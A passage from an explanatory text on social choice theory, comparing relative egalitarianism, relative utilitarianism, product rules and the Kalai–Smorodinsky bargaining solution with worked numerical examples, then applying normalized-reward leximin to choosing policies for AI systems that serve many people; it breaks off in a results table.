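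Dhillon objects that continuity has no clear ethical meaning and replaces it with an extended Pareto axiom, which says that if society is divided into any two groups and both find x at least as good as y, then society must too. People often vote in a similar way, first within smaller units and then across them. Börgers and Choo found errors in both the statement and the proof of Dhillon's main result, and they don't know whether the result can be repaired.

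Börgers and Choo's own derivation concerns the rate at which a planner would trade one person's chance of their best option for another's. Their axioms require that the rate between Ann and Ben depend only on Ann's and Ben's preferences, that it not change when people only revise their opinions of redundant options, and that it treat people alike. For at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, these axioms imply that the rate is always one to one. The proof covers most, but not all, combinations of preferences. Börgers and Choo offer the axioms as a description of how a planner might choose and explicitly do not defend them as ethical principles.

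Karni and Weymark add only one axiom to Harsanyi's, Impartiality. It applies when one person prefers x to y, another prefers y to x, and everybody else is indifferent. If the two preferences are equally strong, measured by differences in normalized utility, society must be indifferent too. Suppose x gives Ann and Ben normalized utilities of (0.7, 0.3) and y gives them (0.5, 0.5), with everybody else indifferent. Moving from x to y would lower Ann's utility by 0.2 and raise Ben's by 0.2, so x and y must tie. In Harsanyi's formula, the tie means that 0.2 times Ann's weight equals 0.2 times Ben's, so their weights are equal. Repeating the comparison for every pair of people shows that all the weights are equal.

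Leximin ranks (0.5, 0.5) above (0.7, 0.3), as does any rule that favours equality at all. An egalitarian can be impartial between Ann and Ben, so that swapping their positions makes no difference, and still hold that whoever is at 0.3 has the stronger claim. Karni and Weymark's axiom excludes that view by assumption. The axiom is a good reason to make the weights equal for someone who already accepts a weighted sum, but it gives an egalitarian no reason to accept a sum.

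There are several other derivations. Karni (1998) uses a different impartiality condition, Segal (2000) concerns the division of resources, and Brandl (2021) covers uncertain events that have no agreed probabilities.

### Must society obey the independence axiom?

In 1967 Diamond objected to the assumption that society's preferences meet the vNM conditions. Suppose Ann and Ben want a single prize equally, and society is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben. The independence axiom then requires society to be indifferent between giving it to Ann outright and tossing a coin. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives Ben a chance. He accepted the axiom for individuals. If Ann likes two holidays equally, she has no reason to prefer a coin toss between them, because she goes on holiday either way. But when the outcomes go to different people, the toss changes how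 society treats them.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who decide on behalf of others should meet, if anything, higher standards of rationality than people who decide for themselves. A trustee who handled risk inconsistently would fail the beneficiaries. The reply is persuasive if the independence axiom is a standard of rationality for society, which Diamond disputed.

Sprumont (2018), in *Belief-weighted Nash aggregation of Savage preferences*, suggests a middle position, that a society can be more rational when its members agree than when they don't. Relative egalitarianism behaves this way. If everyone has the same preferences, everyone's normalized utilities are equal, and society adopts the shared vNM ranking. It violates the independence axiom only when people disagree.

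Harsanyi's standard is also impossible to meet in many real cases. His theorem assumes known, objective probabilities, which limits where it applies (Pivato and Tchouante 2024). Mongin (1995) showed that when people have their own beliefs about probabilities, a society that respects the Pareto Principle and maximizes expected utility under a single set of beliefs must in most cases copy one person's preferences. Sprumont points out that relative utilitarianism then also fails to give society rational preferences in this sense. A defender of the sum therefore can't demand this kind of rationality everywhere. But everyone agrees on the probabilities of a fair coin, so Harsanyi's challenge to relative egalitarianism still applies in that case.

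### Tossing the coin again

A more practical objection is that relative egalitarianism can be inconsistent over time. Suppose the coin selects a. The acceptable options and everyone's preferences have not changed, so relative egalitarianism again ranks a coin toss above a, and a planner who followed it would toss the coin forever. In 1983, Peter Hammond used this kind of inconsistency to defend Harsanyi's approach, arguing that decisions should depend only on what can still happen.

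Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal replied in 1992 that decisions may depend on the past. Ben has had his chance, so fairness no longer requires another toss. This is sensible but hard to build into Sprumont's framework, where the ranking depends only on the acceptable options and people's preferences over them. Listing "a after a fair toss" and "a without a toss" as separate options doesn't help if Ann and Ben care only about who wins. They are then indifferent between the two, and the Pareto Principle requires society to be indifferent as well.

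The planner could instead promise in advance to accept the result of the toss. Acceptable options must be just, and breaking the promise would be unjust, so once the coin has selected a, b is no longer acceptable and the planner has no reason to toss again. The promise, rather than the rule, therefore prevents a second toss.

Promises are harder to arrange when the chance event is something like the weather. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023), in *A Story of Consistency*, describe two colleagues, Jeremy and John, who have to choose between working in a laboratory and working in a café, and whose preferences depend on the weather. Suppose sun and rain are equally likely and their normalized utilities, on a scale that doesn't change with the weather, are as follows:

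| | If sunny | If rainy | Expected the night before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.3) |
| Café | (1, 0.2) | (0.2, 1) | (0.6, 0.6) |

Suppose two people must choose between a café and a laboratory. The laboratory gives each of them 0.3. The café gives one of them 1 and the other 0.2, depending on the morning's weather, so the night before, each expects 0.6 from it. Leximin chooses the café if they decide that night. If they wait until morning, it chooses the laboratory whatever the weather, because one of them would get only 0.2 at the café. Both would therefore want to commit to the café in advance. The sum chooses the café at either time, by 1.2 to 0.6.

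Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos use this kind of consistency to distinguish the sum from maximin. Both rules always choose something, treat people alike, choose an option that everyone likes best if there is one, and are stable under small changes in utility. The sum is the only rule that meets these conditions and, when only the expected utilities are known, still chooses an option it would choose in every state.

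Only maximin meets a different version, which replaces expected utilities with each person's worst case. At the café, each person's worst case is 0.2, so maximin still selects the laboratory, and the sum now switches to it. This second kind of consistency makes sense for people who have no idea how likely rain is. If they know the odds, such consistency is a poor reason to accept 0.3 instead of 0.6.

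The sum is consistent over time only if the planner keeps the original scale. If rain made some options impossible and the planner recalculated everyone's best and worst outcomes, the ranking could change under either rule.

### Fairness before and after the draw

In the earlier example with three people, leximin ranked a coin toss between p and q above r, although the toss leaves either A or B with 0 and r guarantees everyone at least 0.4. Relative egalitarianism gives priority to whoever is worst off before the toss, regardless of how badly the loser does afterwards.

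Fleurbaey compares three lotteries that show what depends on the timing. Adapted to Ann and Ben, they are:

| Lottery | Lowest expected utility | Sum of expected utilities | Expected value of the lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets 1 and Ben gets 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A coin decides who gets 1 and who gets 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| A coin decides whether both get 1 or both get 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

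Relative egalitarianism uses the first column of numbers and ranks the two coin tosses equally. The sum ranks all three lotteries equally. A planner who cares about equality after the draw could use the last column, which ranks the third lottery above the other two. Fleurbaey finds it intuitive that the third lottery is the best and the first is the worst, but none of the columns produces this ranking. In 1997, Elchanan Ben-Porath and colleagues proposed combining a criterion applied before the draw with one applied after it.

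Fleurbaey defends judging the results after the draw. He imagines a device that already contains the winner's name. If we could read the name, an impartial evaluator wouldn't care whether it was Ann's or Ben's, because either way there would be one winner and one loser, and hiding the name doesn't change that. A coin is much the same, since the way someone tosses it determines how it will land. He concludes that tossing a coin is no better than giving the prize to Ann, as long as nobody chose her for a bad reason, such as her being the niece of the king's butler.

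Diamond could reject the first step of this argument. If the name is Ann's and everyone can read it, Ben has no chance, and Diamond thinks Ben is entitled to one. But he would then have to explain why a chance is valuable when the outcome is fixed but hidden. Fleurbaey suggests two answers that don't treat the chance as valuable in itself. A coin toss protects people from biased officials, and gives the eventual loser a period of hope. If hope is the reason, a later toss is better because the hope lasts longer.

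Judging only the results also has a drawback. The expected lowest utility is 0 for the coin between p and q, so this criterion prefers not only r but also an option that gives A, B and C only 0.1 each for certain, even though all three would rather have the coin. Fleurbaey accepts such violations of the Pareto Principle because the evaluator knows that one of the people attracted by the coin is sure to lose. Relative egalitarianism instead respects their unanimous preference. That seems right for places on a committee, but if 0 means death and 0.4 means a serious injury, it is much less obvious that agreeing to the gamble makes it fair.

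### What each rule costs

Relative utilitarianism also chooses r, though for a different reason. The total for r is 1.8, while p, q and the coin between them each total 1.5. Compared with the coin, r gives C 0.5 more and takes only 0.1 each from A and B. More generally, maximizing the sum never requires a lottery, because a lottery's total is an average of its options' totals, so some sure option always does at least as well. This is convenient for a planner who can't randomize or who has to give a reason for the final choice.

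The total utility that can be lost by following leximin grows with the size of the group. Suppose one option gives one person 0.51 and 999 people 0.52, and another gives the first person 0.50 and everyone else 1. Leximin ranks the first option higher because the worst-off person gets 0.01 more, even though each of the other 999 gets 0.48 less. The totals are 519.99 and 999.5. If the numbers are probabilities of surviving, following leximin means an average of about 480 deaths instead of half a death, to raise one person's chances from 50 to 51 percent.

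Few people would choose that, but many have a weaker preference of the same kind. Fleurbaey cites Thomas Schelling's observation that people are much more willing to rescue identified victims than to prevent a larger number of uncertain deaths in the future. He explains this partly by the inequality in survival chances before anyone knows the outcome. Concern for this inequality can be reasonable without outweighing 480 deaths.

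The sum has the opposite fault. If 999 people each gain 0.0011, their total gain of about 1.1 is enough to justify moving one person from their best option to their worst. Among a million people, gains of slightly more than a millionth each would be enough. Small gains are also the hardest to measure. Independent errors that are as likely to be high as low will largely cancel out in a large group, but a shared tendency to exaggerate will not.

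Neither rule is fully continuous. Börgers and Choo give an example with three options that one person values at 1, 0.5 + ε and 0, and the other at 0, 0.5 − 0.5ε and 1. The totals are 1, 1 + 0.5ε and 1, so the middle option is strictly best for any positive ε, but all three tie when ε is 0. Near the tie, switching options barely changes the total, though it can change each person's utility a lot. Under leximin, as the earlier example of C showed, a small change in one person's utilities can also halve what somebody else gets from the best lottery and greatly reduce the total.

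### Multiplying utilities instead

A planner can avoid the most extreme results of both rules by multiplying normalized utilities. The product is 0 for p, q and s, 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.16 for r, and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 for the coin, so r ranks first. r is also the best lottery, but only narrowly. Shifting 10 percent of the probability from r to the coin gives (0.41, 0.41, 0.95), with a product of about 0.1597. In the example with 1,000 people, the product is 0.5 for the option that gives 999 of them a utility of 1, and practically zero for the other option.

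In 1950, John Nash used a product of utility gains to solve bargaining problems. In 1979, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura adapted it to rank lotteries when everyone agrees on the worst outcome. Sprumont drops that restriction and measures each person's utility from their own worst outcome. He mainly studies people who disagree about probabilities, and lets their weights in the product depend on their beliefs. When people agree on the probabilities, Anonymity makes the weights equal.

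His central axiom, Independence of Harmless Expansions, requires the ranking of existing options to stay the same when new ones become available, as long as nobody finds a new option worse than their old worst. Adding a harmless option that becomes someone's new best therefore doesn't change the ranking. The axiom leads to a product because doubling all of one person's utilities doubles every option's product and leaves the ranking unchanged. The planner has to know each person's utility from their worst option (the 0 on their scale) but not from their best (the 1). Sprumont's independence condition is stronger than Dhillon and Mertens's, but he drops their requirement that society have vNM preferences.

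He illustrates the advantage with research into two diseases. One person has disease A and the other has disease B, and for each disease there may be no treatment (worth 0 to the patient), a good one (0.5) or an excellent one (1). The sum is the same whether only A or only B gets a good treatment. Researchers then discover that an excellent treatment for B is impossible. A good treatment is now the best possible outcome for the second patient, so its normalized utility rises from 0.5 to 1, and the sum is higher if B gets the treatment. Leximin also changes from a tie to ranking B's treatment higher, because (0, 1) ranks above (0.5, 0). The product is 0 for both options before and after the discovery.

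The product is 0 whenever somebody is at 0, however well or badly the others do. It therefore can't distinguish (0, 1, 1) from (0, 0.1, 0.1), although the first is better for two people and worse for nobody. Sprumont's theorem requires society to prefer one option to another only when everyone strictly prefers it. This condition is weaker than the Pareto Principle, which leximin and the sum both satisfy. The product also gives great weight to people close to 0. Raising one person from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles the product, which offsets another person's fall from 1 to 0.5.

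Multiplying the utilities does not solve the problem of timing either. A coin toss between a and b has a product of 0.25, while a and b each have a product of 0, so maximizing the product also means tossing again after the coin lands. If the laboratory is worth 0.5 to both Jeremy and John, its product is 0.25, which is higher than the café's in the morning (0.2) but lower than the café's the night before (0.36).

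### When each rule is the better choice

Relative egalitarianism is most attractive when people have equal claims to something they can't all have, such as a place on a citizens' assembly, and the possible lotteries all have the same sum of normalized utilities. The planner should be able to run a draw that people can check and will accept as final, and losing it should be tolerable. It also helps if the best lottery under leximin doesn't impose large losses on many people to give one person a tiny gain.

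The sum is better suited to large groups and to long series of decisions in which different people lose each time. Someone who loses 0.3 in one decision and gains 0.2 in each of the next three ends up ahead. A planner who protected the worst-off person every time might have prevented all four changes. The sum is also better suited to decisions that depend on new information, because the planner can wait for the facts without abandoning a plan that everyone preferred.

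These advantages depend on different people losing each time. If the same 60 percent of a town opposes the same 40 percent on every yes-or-no question, the sum always gives the minority nothing. Leximin would give the minority an even chance of getting its way, and the product would give it a 40 percent chance. The product is also worth considering when people know their worst possible result but can't yet tell how good the best one might be, as with research into a new treatment.

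## When the rule agrees with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

Relative egalitarianism and the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution are both meant to give people equal shares of what they could have had. A planner applying relative egalitarianism measures those shares from each person's worst acceptable option, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution measures them from what each person gets if they refuse an agreement. With two people, the methods select the same result when these starting points coincide.

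### The bargaining problem and the formula

A bargaining problem consists of a set S of utility vectors, one for each possible agreement or lottery over agreements, and a disagreement point d, the utilities people get if they reach no agreement. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, uses the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides have to agree on the tariff that the country will charge on imports from the Union during accession. If they fail, the old tariff stays and the country doesn't join. Either side can bring about this outcome by withholding its consent.

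The ideal point lists the most that each person could get from an agreement that leaves nobody below disagreement. If a_i is person i's entry in that list, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution maximizes the smallest value of

(x_i − d_i) / (a_i − d_i)

over all agreements x that leave nobody below disagreement. The fraction is person i's gain as a share of the largest gain that person could hope for. On a graph, the solution is the last feasible point on a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point.

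In the simplest version of the accession example, a tariff of t, between 0 and 1, is worth t to the country and 1 − t to the Union, and disagreement is worth 0 to both. Each side could gain at most 1, so the solution is a tariff of 0.5. Kıbrıs then supposes that the country is more risk-averse and values the tariff at √t. The two sides' gains are now equal when √t = 1 − t, so the tariff falls to about 0.38. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that a bargainer generally benefits from a more cautious opponent. Relative egalitarianism's 0-to-1 scale has the same effect, as the earlier case of a more cautious Ben showed.

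### Where the two methods differ

| | Relative egalitarianism | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | Options and people's preferences over them | A set of utility vectors and a disagreement point |
| Produces | A ranking of all acceptable options and lotteries | One utility vector |
| A person's 0 | Their worst acceptable option | Disagreement |
| A person's 1 | Their best acceptable option | Their best outcome that leaves nobody below disagreement |

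A ranking is more useful than a bargaining solution when the best lottery is unavailable, for example because the law forbids drawing lots. The planner can then choose the highest-ranked sure option, which a bargaining solution doesn't identify.

The different zeros can change the result. Suppose Ann and Ben are again choosing between a, which gives them (1, 0), and b, which gives them (0, 1). Lotteries between the two produce every point on the line segment x + y = 1, and relative egalitarianism selects (0.5, 0.5). Now suppose that without an agreement Ann would get 0.2 and Ben 0. Ann will not accept less than 0.2, so Ben can get at most 0.8, while Ann can still get 1. Each could therefore gain at most 0.8. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them equal shares of their maximum gains, so x − 0.2 = y, and the result is (0.6, 0.4), a gain of 0.4 each.

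This calculation depends on excluding outcomes that Ann would refuse when determining Ben's ideal. A variant that Kalai and Rosenthal proposed in 1978 includes them, which raises Ben's ideal to 1 and changes the result to about (0.56, 0.44). Ben does better because his gain is now measured against an outcome he could never have obtained, so it is a smaller fraction of his ideal. Chen (2000), in *Individual monotonicity and the leximin solution*, shows that including such outcomes can also make an axiom much stronger, because people must then benefit from certain new opportunities across the entire feasible set.

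A fixed disagreement point also prevents one of the manipulations described earlier. Maya and Tom had raw utilities of (10, 3) for a, (4, 10) for b and (0, 0) for d. If d is the disagreement point, both methods choose a lottery with a 46 percent chance of a, which gives each of them about 68 percent of their largest possible gain. Under relative egalitarianism, Maya could raise the chance of a to 63 percent by adding e, which gives Tom −10. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, adding e has no effect, because Tom's gains are still measured from d and e doesn't increase either person's largest possible gain.

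Adding g still works for Tom, however, because g gives him 20 and leaves Maya exactly at her disagreement level, so it counts towards his ideal. His largest possible gain doubles, and Maya's utility under the solution falls from about 6.8 to 5.4.

### Why they coincide for two people

Suppose disagreement would give both people their worst acceptable outcome. The disagreement point is then (0, 0) in normalized utilities. Nobody can fall below it, so the ideal point is (1, 1), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula reduces to maximizing the lower of the two normalized utilities, which is also the first step of leximin.

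When the lower of the two utilities is as high as possible, the two must be equal. Suppose a lottery gives Ann 0.6 and Ben 0.8. If the planner moves 10 percent of the probability to Ann's favourite option, she gets 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64 and Ben still gets at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the lower utility rises from 0.6 to 0.64. Whenever the utilities differ, a small enough shift towards the worse-off person's favourite option raises the lower utility, because that person gains from any utility below 1 and the other person stays above the old minimum.

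The equal point is also efficient. If another lottery made one person better off and the other no worse off, it would raise either both utilities or only one. If it raised only one, a further small shift in probability would raise the minimum. So no such lottery exists, and the best lottery under leximin gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky utilities. This requires only that neither person be indifferent between all the acceptable options.

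The disagreement point does not have to be one of those options. When Ann and Ben have only a and b, no acceptable outcome gives both of them 0. A planner can add a fictitious outcome that does, and use it as the disagreement point, without changing either person's best or worst outcome. Both methods then select the fair coin toss between a and b.

### With three people, equal shares can waste gains

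With three people, unlike with two, two of them can block each other from gaining while the third could still gain. In the earlier variant with r = (0.5, 0.5, 1), A and B can't both get more than 0.5. If disagreement gives everyone 0, the last feasible point on the line from the disagreement point to the ideal point is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Requiring equal shares therefore deprives C of half of the possible gain without helping A or B. Maximizing the smallest share doesn't decide between (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 1), because the smallest share is 0.5 in both.

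Imai repairs this by maximizing the smallest share first, then the second-smallest, and so on. In the example, his solution gives C the full 1. When disagreement is everyone's worst outcome, this procedure is leximin applied to normalized utilities, so it gives the same utilities as the best lottery under relative egalitarianism for any number of people. The two still agree only on the top of the ranking. Imai adds that a suitable restatement of his result yields axioms for choosing by leximin in John Rawls's sense, which gives priority to the worst-off.

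### Solidarity in one theorem, compromise in the other

The two methods derive equality from different axioms. In Nash's bargaining theory, removing agreements that people wouldn't have chosen must not change the result. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced that condition with Individual Monotonicity, which requires that a person not end up worse off when new agreements become possible and nobody else's ideal changes. Their other three axioms are efficiency, symmetry (people in identical positions get the same) and independence from the zero and unit of each person's utility scale.

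Alvin Roth noted in 1979 that a weaker condition, Restricted Monotonicity, is enough. It requires that nobody lose when new agreements become possible but everybody's ideal stays the same. Nash's solution violates even this condition. Suppose disagreement gives both people 0, and the possible agreements are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and lotteries over them. Nash's solution maximizes the product of gains, so it selects (0.75, 0.75). If (1, 0.7) also becomes possible, Nash's solution moves there, and the second person loses 0.05 even though the pair has only gained options. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves instead to about (0.77, 0.77).

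For two people, Restricted Monotonicity leads to equality in a few steps, which Kıbrıs sets out:

1. Rescale utilities so that disagreement is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). Let (k, k) be the efficient point where both people have the same utility.
2. Consider a smaller problem in which the only possibilities are (k, k), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and lotteries over them. The two people are in identical positions, so symmetry and efficiency select (k, k).
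3. Restore the other agreements. Nobody's ideal changes, so by Restricted Monotonicity each person must get at least k.
4. Since (k, k) is efficient in the full problem too, no other agreement gives both people at least k.

The third step contains what Sprumont calls a solidarity requirement, that everyone should benefit from an expansion of opportunities or at least not be harmed by it. His own axiom, Independence of Inessential Expansions, keeps the ranking of the old options unchanged but allows society to choose a new option that makes somebody worse off. In his theorem, equality comes from Preference for Compromise rather than from solidarity.

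The difference becomes important with three people. Suppose two options give A, B and C normalized utilities of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and disagreement, which is also an acceptable option, gives everyone 0. Every efficient lottery gives C 1, and leximin selects (0.5, 0.5, 1). If we add an option with utilities (1, 1, 0), nobody's best or worst outcome changes, but the three people are now in identical positions. The only efficient way to treat them alike gives each 2/3, so C loses a third of the possible gain.

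So for three people, no method can combine efficiency, symmetry and Restricted Monotonicity in general. Imai keeps efficiency and symmetry, and requires Individual Monotonicity only on what he calls comparable domains. This impossibility doesn't affect relative egalitarianism, because none of Sprumont's axioms rules out C's loss. The loss seems acceptable in this case, since C's earlier advantage arose because no option suited both A and B.

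### Roemer's objection to utility sets

John Roemer argued in 1986 that a bargaining problem leaves out too much. A set of utility vectors doesn't show what people are dividing, and very different situations can produce the same set. In *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, de Clippel (2009) illustrates this with several two-person problems. In one, two risk-neutral people can divide up to $4. In another, the first person's possible profits are four times as large. In a third, they again have $4, but the first person likes risk and the second dislikes it.

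With suitable utility scales, all three problems produce the same set of vectors, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution must select the same utilities in each. These utilities correspond to $2 each in the first problem and to $8 and $2 on average in the second. In the third, they correspond to a coin toss for the whole $4, because a sure $2 would be worth less than half of the maximum to the first person and more than half to the second. Each result may seem reasonable, but it's hard to see why accepting the first should commit anyone to the others.

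This objection applies most strongly to Restricted Monotonicity. The usual justification for the axiom is that nobody should lose when a group acquires more resources. But the utility set can also grow because someone's preferences change. Suppose options a and b give Ann and Ben utilities of (1, 0) and (0, 1), a third option c gives (0.6, 0.6), and disagreement gives (0, 0). The solution is c. Ann then comes to like c more, so that it gives (0.9, 0.6). Her ideal is unchanged and the set of utility vectors has grown, so the axiom requires that Ben not lose. He gains, because the solution is now a lottery with a 77 percent chance of c and a 23 percent chance of b, worth about 0.69 to each of them.

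Nobody has acquired any resources in this example. Ann's 0.69 and her earlier 0.6 are utilities under different preferences, so the higher number doesn't show that she is better off. Sprumont considers it meaningless to require that utilities rise in such a case.

Roemer's *Welfarism and Axiomatic Bargaining Theory* (1990) restates Nash's axioms for a procedure that takes the underlying situation into account, selecting a lottery based on people's utility functions, the available lotteries and a fallback. In that form, the axioms hardly restrict the procedure, because they no longer link situations that have only their utility set in common.

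### De Clippel's and Nehring's alternatives

De Clippel restores the link with a more transparent axiom, under which the solution must not depend on preferences between infeasible outcomes. This excludes, for example, finding the sure sum of money that each person considers as good as a given lottery and then applying leximin to those sums. The sums may not be feasible outcomes, so people's preferences over them should have no influence.

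An example from Roemer shows how much the axiom excludes. Either one person gets a silver dollar, or another gets a Rolls-Royce, or neither gets anything. Nash's solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and relative egalitarianism all give the two prizes equal probabilities. Leximin applied to equivalent sums of money would almost always select the dollar, because otherwise the first person's sum would be far below the second's. Roemer also expected real bargainers to give the dollar a much higher probability than the car. De Clippel jokes that he would give up the dollar and let the other person have the car, but adds that his theory assumes selfish bargainers.

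With his axiom and a version of Restricted Monotonicity that holds preferences fixed, de Clippel derives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for two people who bargain over bundles of at least two goods. The proof fails if there is only one good, such as money. Suppose two risk-neutral people can choose to give $30 to the first, give $10 to the second, or compromise on $21 for the first and $7 for the second. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution selects the compromise, which gives each person 70 percent of their maximum. De Clippel describes another procedure that satisfies all the axioms in the one-good case but favours whoever could receive more. Here it gives the first person a one-in-six chance of the whole $30 and otherwise selects the compromise, so the two can expect 75 and 58 percent of their maximums on average.

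With several goods, the procedure would have to compare the people's best bundles using other bundles that may not be feasible, which the axiom forbids. *On the redundancy of the implicit welfarist axiom in bargaining theory* (2015), the published version of the argument, keeps the condition on the number of goods. This limitation is awkward because dividing a sum of money is the most familiar bargaining problem.

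Sprumont's theorem covers any number of people. It also changes what is at issue in Roemer's objection, because the use of normalized utilities is a conclusion of the theorem, not an assumption. Someone who thinks the silver dollar and the Rolls-Royce call for different odds can therefore reject a specific assumption, either Independence of Inessential Expansions or the restriction to preferences over acceptable options.

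Klaus Nehring's theory of choice under ignorance leads to a similar formula without any bargaining. Nehring in effect treats each possible state of the world as a separate person who is certain that it will occur, and scales that person's utilities from 0 to 1. The theory then selects an efficient lottery over acts that makes these scaled utilities equal. It recommends tossing a coin, for example, if a traveller can pack either an umbrella or sunscreen and has no idea whether to expect rain or sun.

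The axioms formalize complete ignorance, so they avoid Roemer's objection about resources and solidarity. But they offer little support for relative egalitarianism as a rule of fairness, because Ann and Ben know who they are and so don't have the ignorance that gives the traveller a reason to hedge between rain and sun.

### When disagreement should be the zero

A planner with the authority to decide usually has no disagreement point. If residents can't agree on a site for the waste plant, the council still picks one, and no resident can impose a different outcome by refusing.

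The case for the disagreement point is strongest when people can walk away and everyone knows what would happen if they did. Suppose Ann would get 0.7 without an agreement and Ben would get 0. She has no reason to accept the (0.5, 0.5) that relative egalitarianism selects. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives (0.85, 0.15), which both prefer to disagreement.

An arbitrator should use the fallback to which people are entitled, which may differ from the one they could bring about. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* describes an arbitrator whose division "fairly" reflects the parties' bargaining strength. That is appropriate if Ann's 0.2 in the earlier example comes from her own savings or a valid contract. But suppose Ann and Ben would each have 0.2 without an agreement, which leads to (0.5, 0.5), and Ann then threatens to destroy Ben's 0.2 unless he agrees.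 Using (0.2, 0) as the disagreement point would give Ann an extra 0.1 for making the threat.

If the fallback is legitimate, a planner can also build it into relative egalitarianism by declaring unacceptable any prospect that leaves someone worse off than the fallback. This takes some care, because the acceptable set normally includes every lottery over the acceptable sure options. With a fallback of (0.2, 0), excluding b because it gives Ann 0 would also exclude the lotteries that both people want. The planner should instead list a lottery with a 20 percent chance of a and an 80 percent chance of b as a single option. The options are then (1, 0), (0.2, 0.8) and the fallback. Rescaling turns them into (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and leximin selects an even chance of the first two, which gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky result of (0.6, 0.4).

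That result is still a lottery, with a 60 percent chance of a and a 40 percent chance of b. If b comes up, Ann gets 0 and would rather have her fallback of 0.2. So before the draw, she has to give up the right to walk away.

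## Applying the rule to AI systems that serve many people

A developer whose AI system serves many people is in much the same position as the council with its waste plant. The developer chooses one way for the system to behave, and the users don't bargain with one another. Researchers often represent what each person or group wants with a reward function, which assigns a number to everything the system might do. If they learn a separate function for each group, the functions have no common scale, so the researchers must decide how to scale the rewards before comparing or adding them.

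Relative egalitarianism would make that decision by normalizing the rewards. No published AI system appears to use the exact rule, although several use parts of it. The worked examples below are therefore inferences from the definition, and published findings are attributed to studies by name.

### Choosing a policy for a system that acts over time

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a system that acts step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A policy specifies how likely the system is to take each action in each state. Each person has a reward for every pair of a state and an action, and their expected return is their average reward per step in the long run. (Some versions give less weight to later steps.)

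Expected return is linear in how often the policy visits each pair. If a robot spends 60 percent of its time on a pair worth 2 to Ann and 40 percent on a pair worth −1, her return is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. In general, person i's return is

J_i = Σ d(s, a) · R_i(s, a),

where d(s, a) is how often the system is in state s and takes action a. These frequencies, called occupancies, have to meet a few linear constraints. They cannot be negative, they add up to 1, and the system must enter each state as often as it leaves it. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the well-known method that follows for a single reward function. A linear program finds the best occupancies, and dividing d(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of action a in that state.

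The same method works for relative egalitarianism:

1. For each person, solve one linear program for the highest possible return and another for the lowest.
2. Normalize everyone's returns between these endpoints.
3. Run the leximin sequence of linear programs, with occupancies in place of the probabilities of options.
4. Convert the resulting occupancies into a policy.

This fits Sprumont's framework if the options are the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. With 243 states and six actions, there are 6^243 of these policies (a 190-digit number), but the linear programs need only 1,458 occupancies, one for each pair of state and action.

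The first step brings back the problem of extreme outcomes, since a household robot's worst policy for Ann might be to break everything she owns. The developer can exclude harmful actions by fixing their occupancies at 0, which only adds linear constraints.

When there are too many states to list, Hartman and colleagues' reduction suggests another approach. The reduction requires only a procedure that maximizes weighted sums of people's utilities. For policies, this procedure is ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to maximize a weighted sum of the reward functions. The result would be a lottery over several trained policies. However, to find the zero point of each person's utility scale, the developer would have to train a policy that serves that person as badly as the constraints allow, presumably only in simulation.

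### Measuring shares of policies instead of ranges

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) is the published work closest to this calculation. It defines the same normalization and computes a leximin policy as a baseline, but it applies leximin to raw returns and uses normalized returns to report the policy's results.

Alamdari and colleagues recommend a fairness rule, max-quantile, that essentially applies Sprumont's share measure to policies. For each person, the rule finds the share of policies that are no better for that person than a given policy, and it chooses the policy whose lowest share is highest. The two measures are identical when there is only one state, because a policy is then a lottery over actions. With more states, the shares can differ because Alamdari and colleagues measure volume in the set of occupancies, not in the set of lotteries over deterministic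 policies. They also suggest breaking ties by the sum of returns, whereas Sprumont's example uses leximin.

Max-quantile compares people by the share of policies that are no better for them, which can reverse who counts as worse off under normalized returns. Suppose a system has one state and three actions, and takes each action a third of the time. Ann likes only the first action, so her normalized return is 1/3. Ben dislikes only the first action, so his is 2/3. But more than half of all policies take the first action less than a third of the time, so the system's policy is at least as good for Ann as 56 percent of all policies, and for Ben as only 44 percent. Max-quantile therefore counts Ben as worse off, although he gets an action he likes twice as often as Ann does.

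One advantage of shares is that their guarantee doesn't weaken as the group grows. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives everyone a share of at least 1/e, or about 37 percent. With normalized returns, if n people each want a different action in the same state, no policy can guarantee them all more than 1/n. Alamdari and colleagues use this case to show that no guarantee above 1/e is possible for shares, but their calculation fits people who each dislike a different action.

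The sensitivity of shares to duplicate options is a practical drawback here, because software often has several commands that do the same thing.

Alamdari and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated inspection problem with five warehouses. Each warehouse could be normal, at risk or having an incident, and the system could inspect at most one at a time. People lost 100 to 250 points, multiplied by a personal factor from 0.25 to the number of people, for an incident at a warehouse they cared about. The results below are averages over ten simulated instances. A Gini index of 0 means everyone has the same normalized return. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the normalized returns, and higher values are better.

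| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin on raw returns | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
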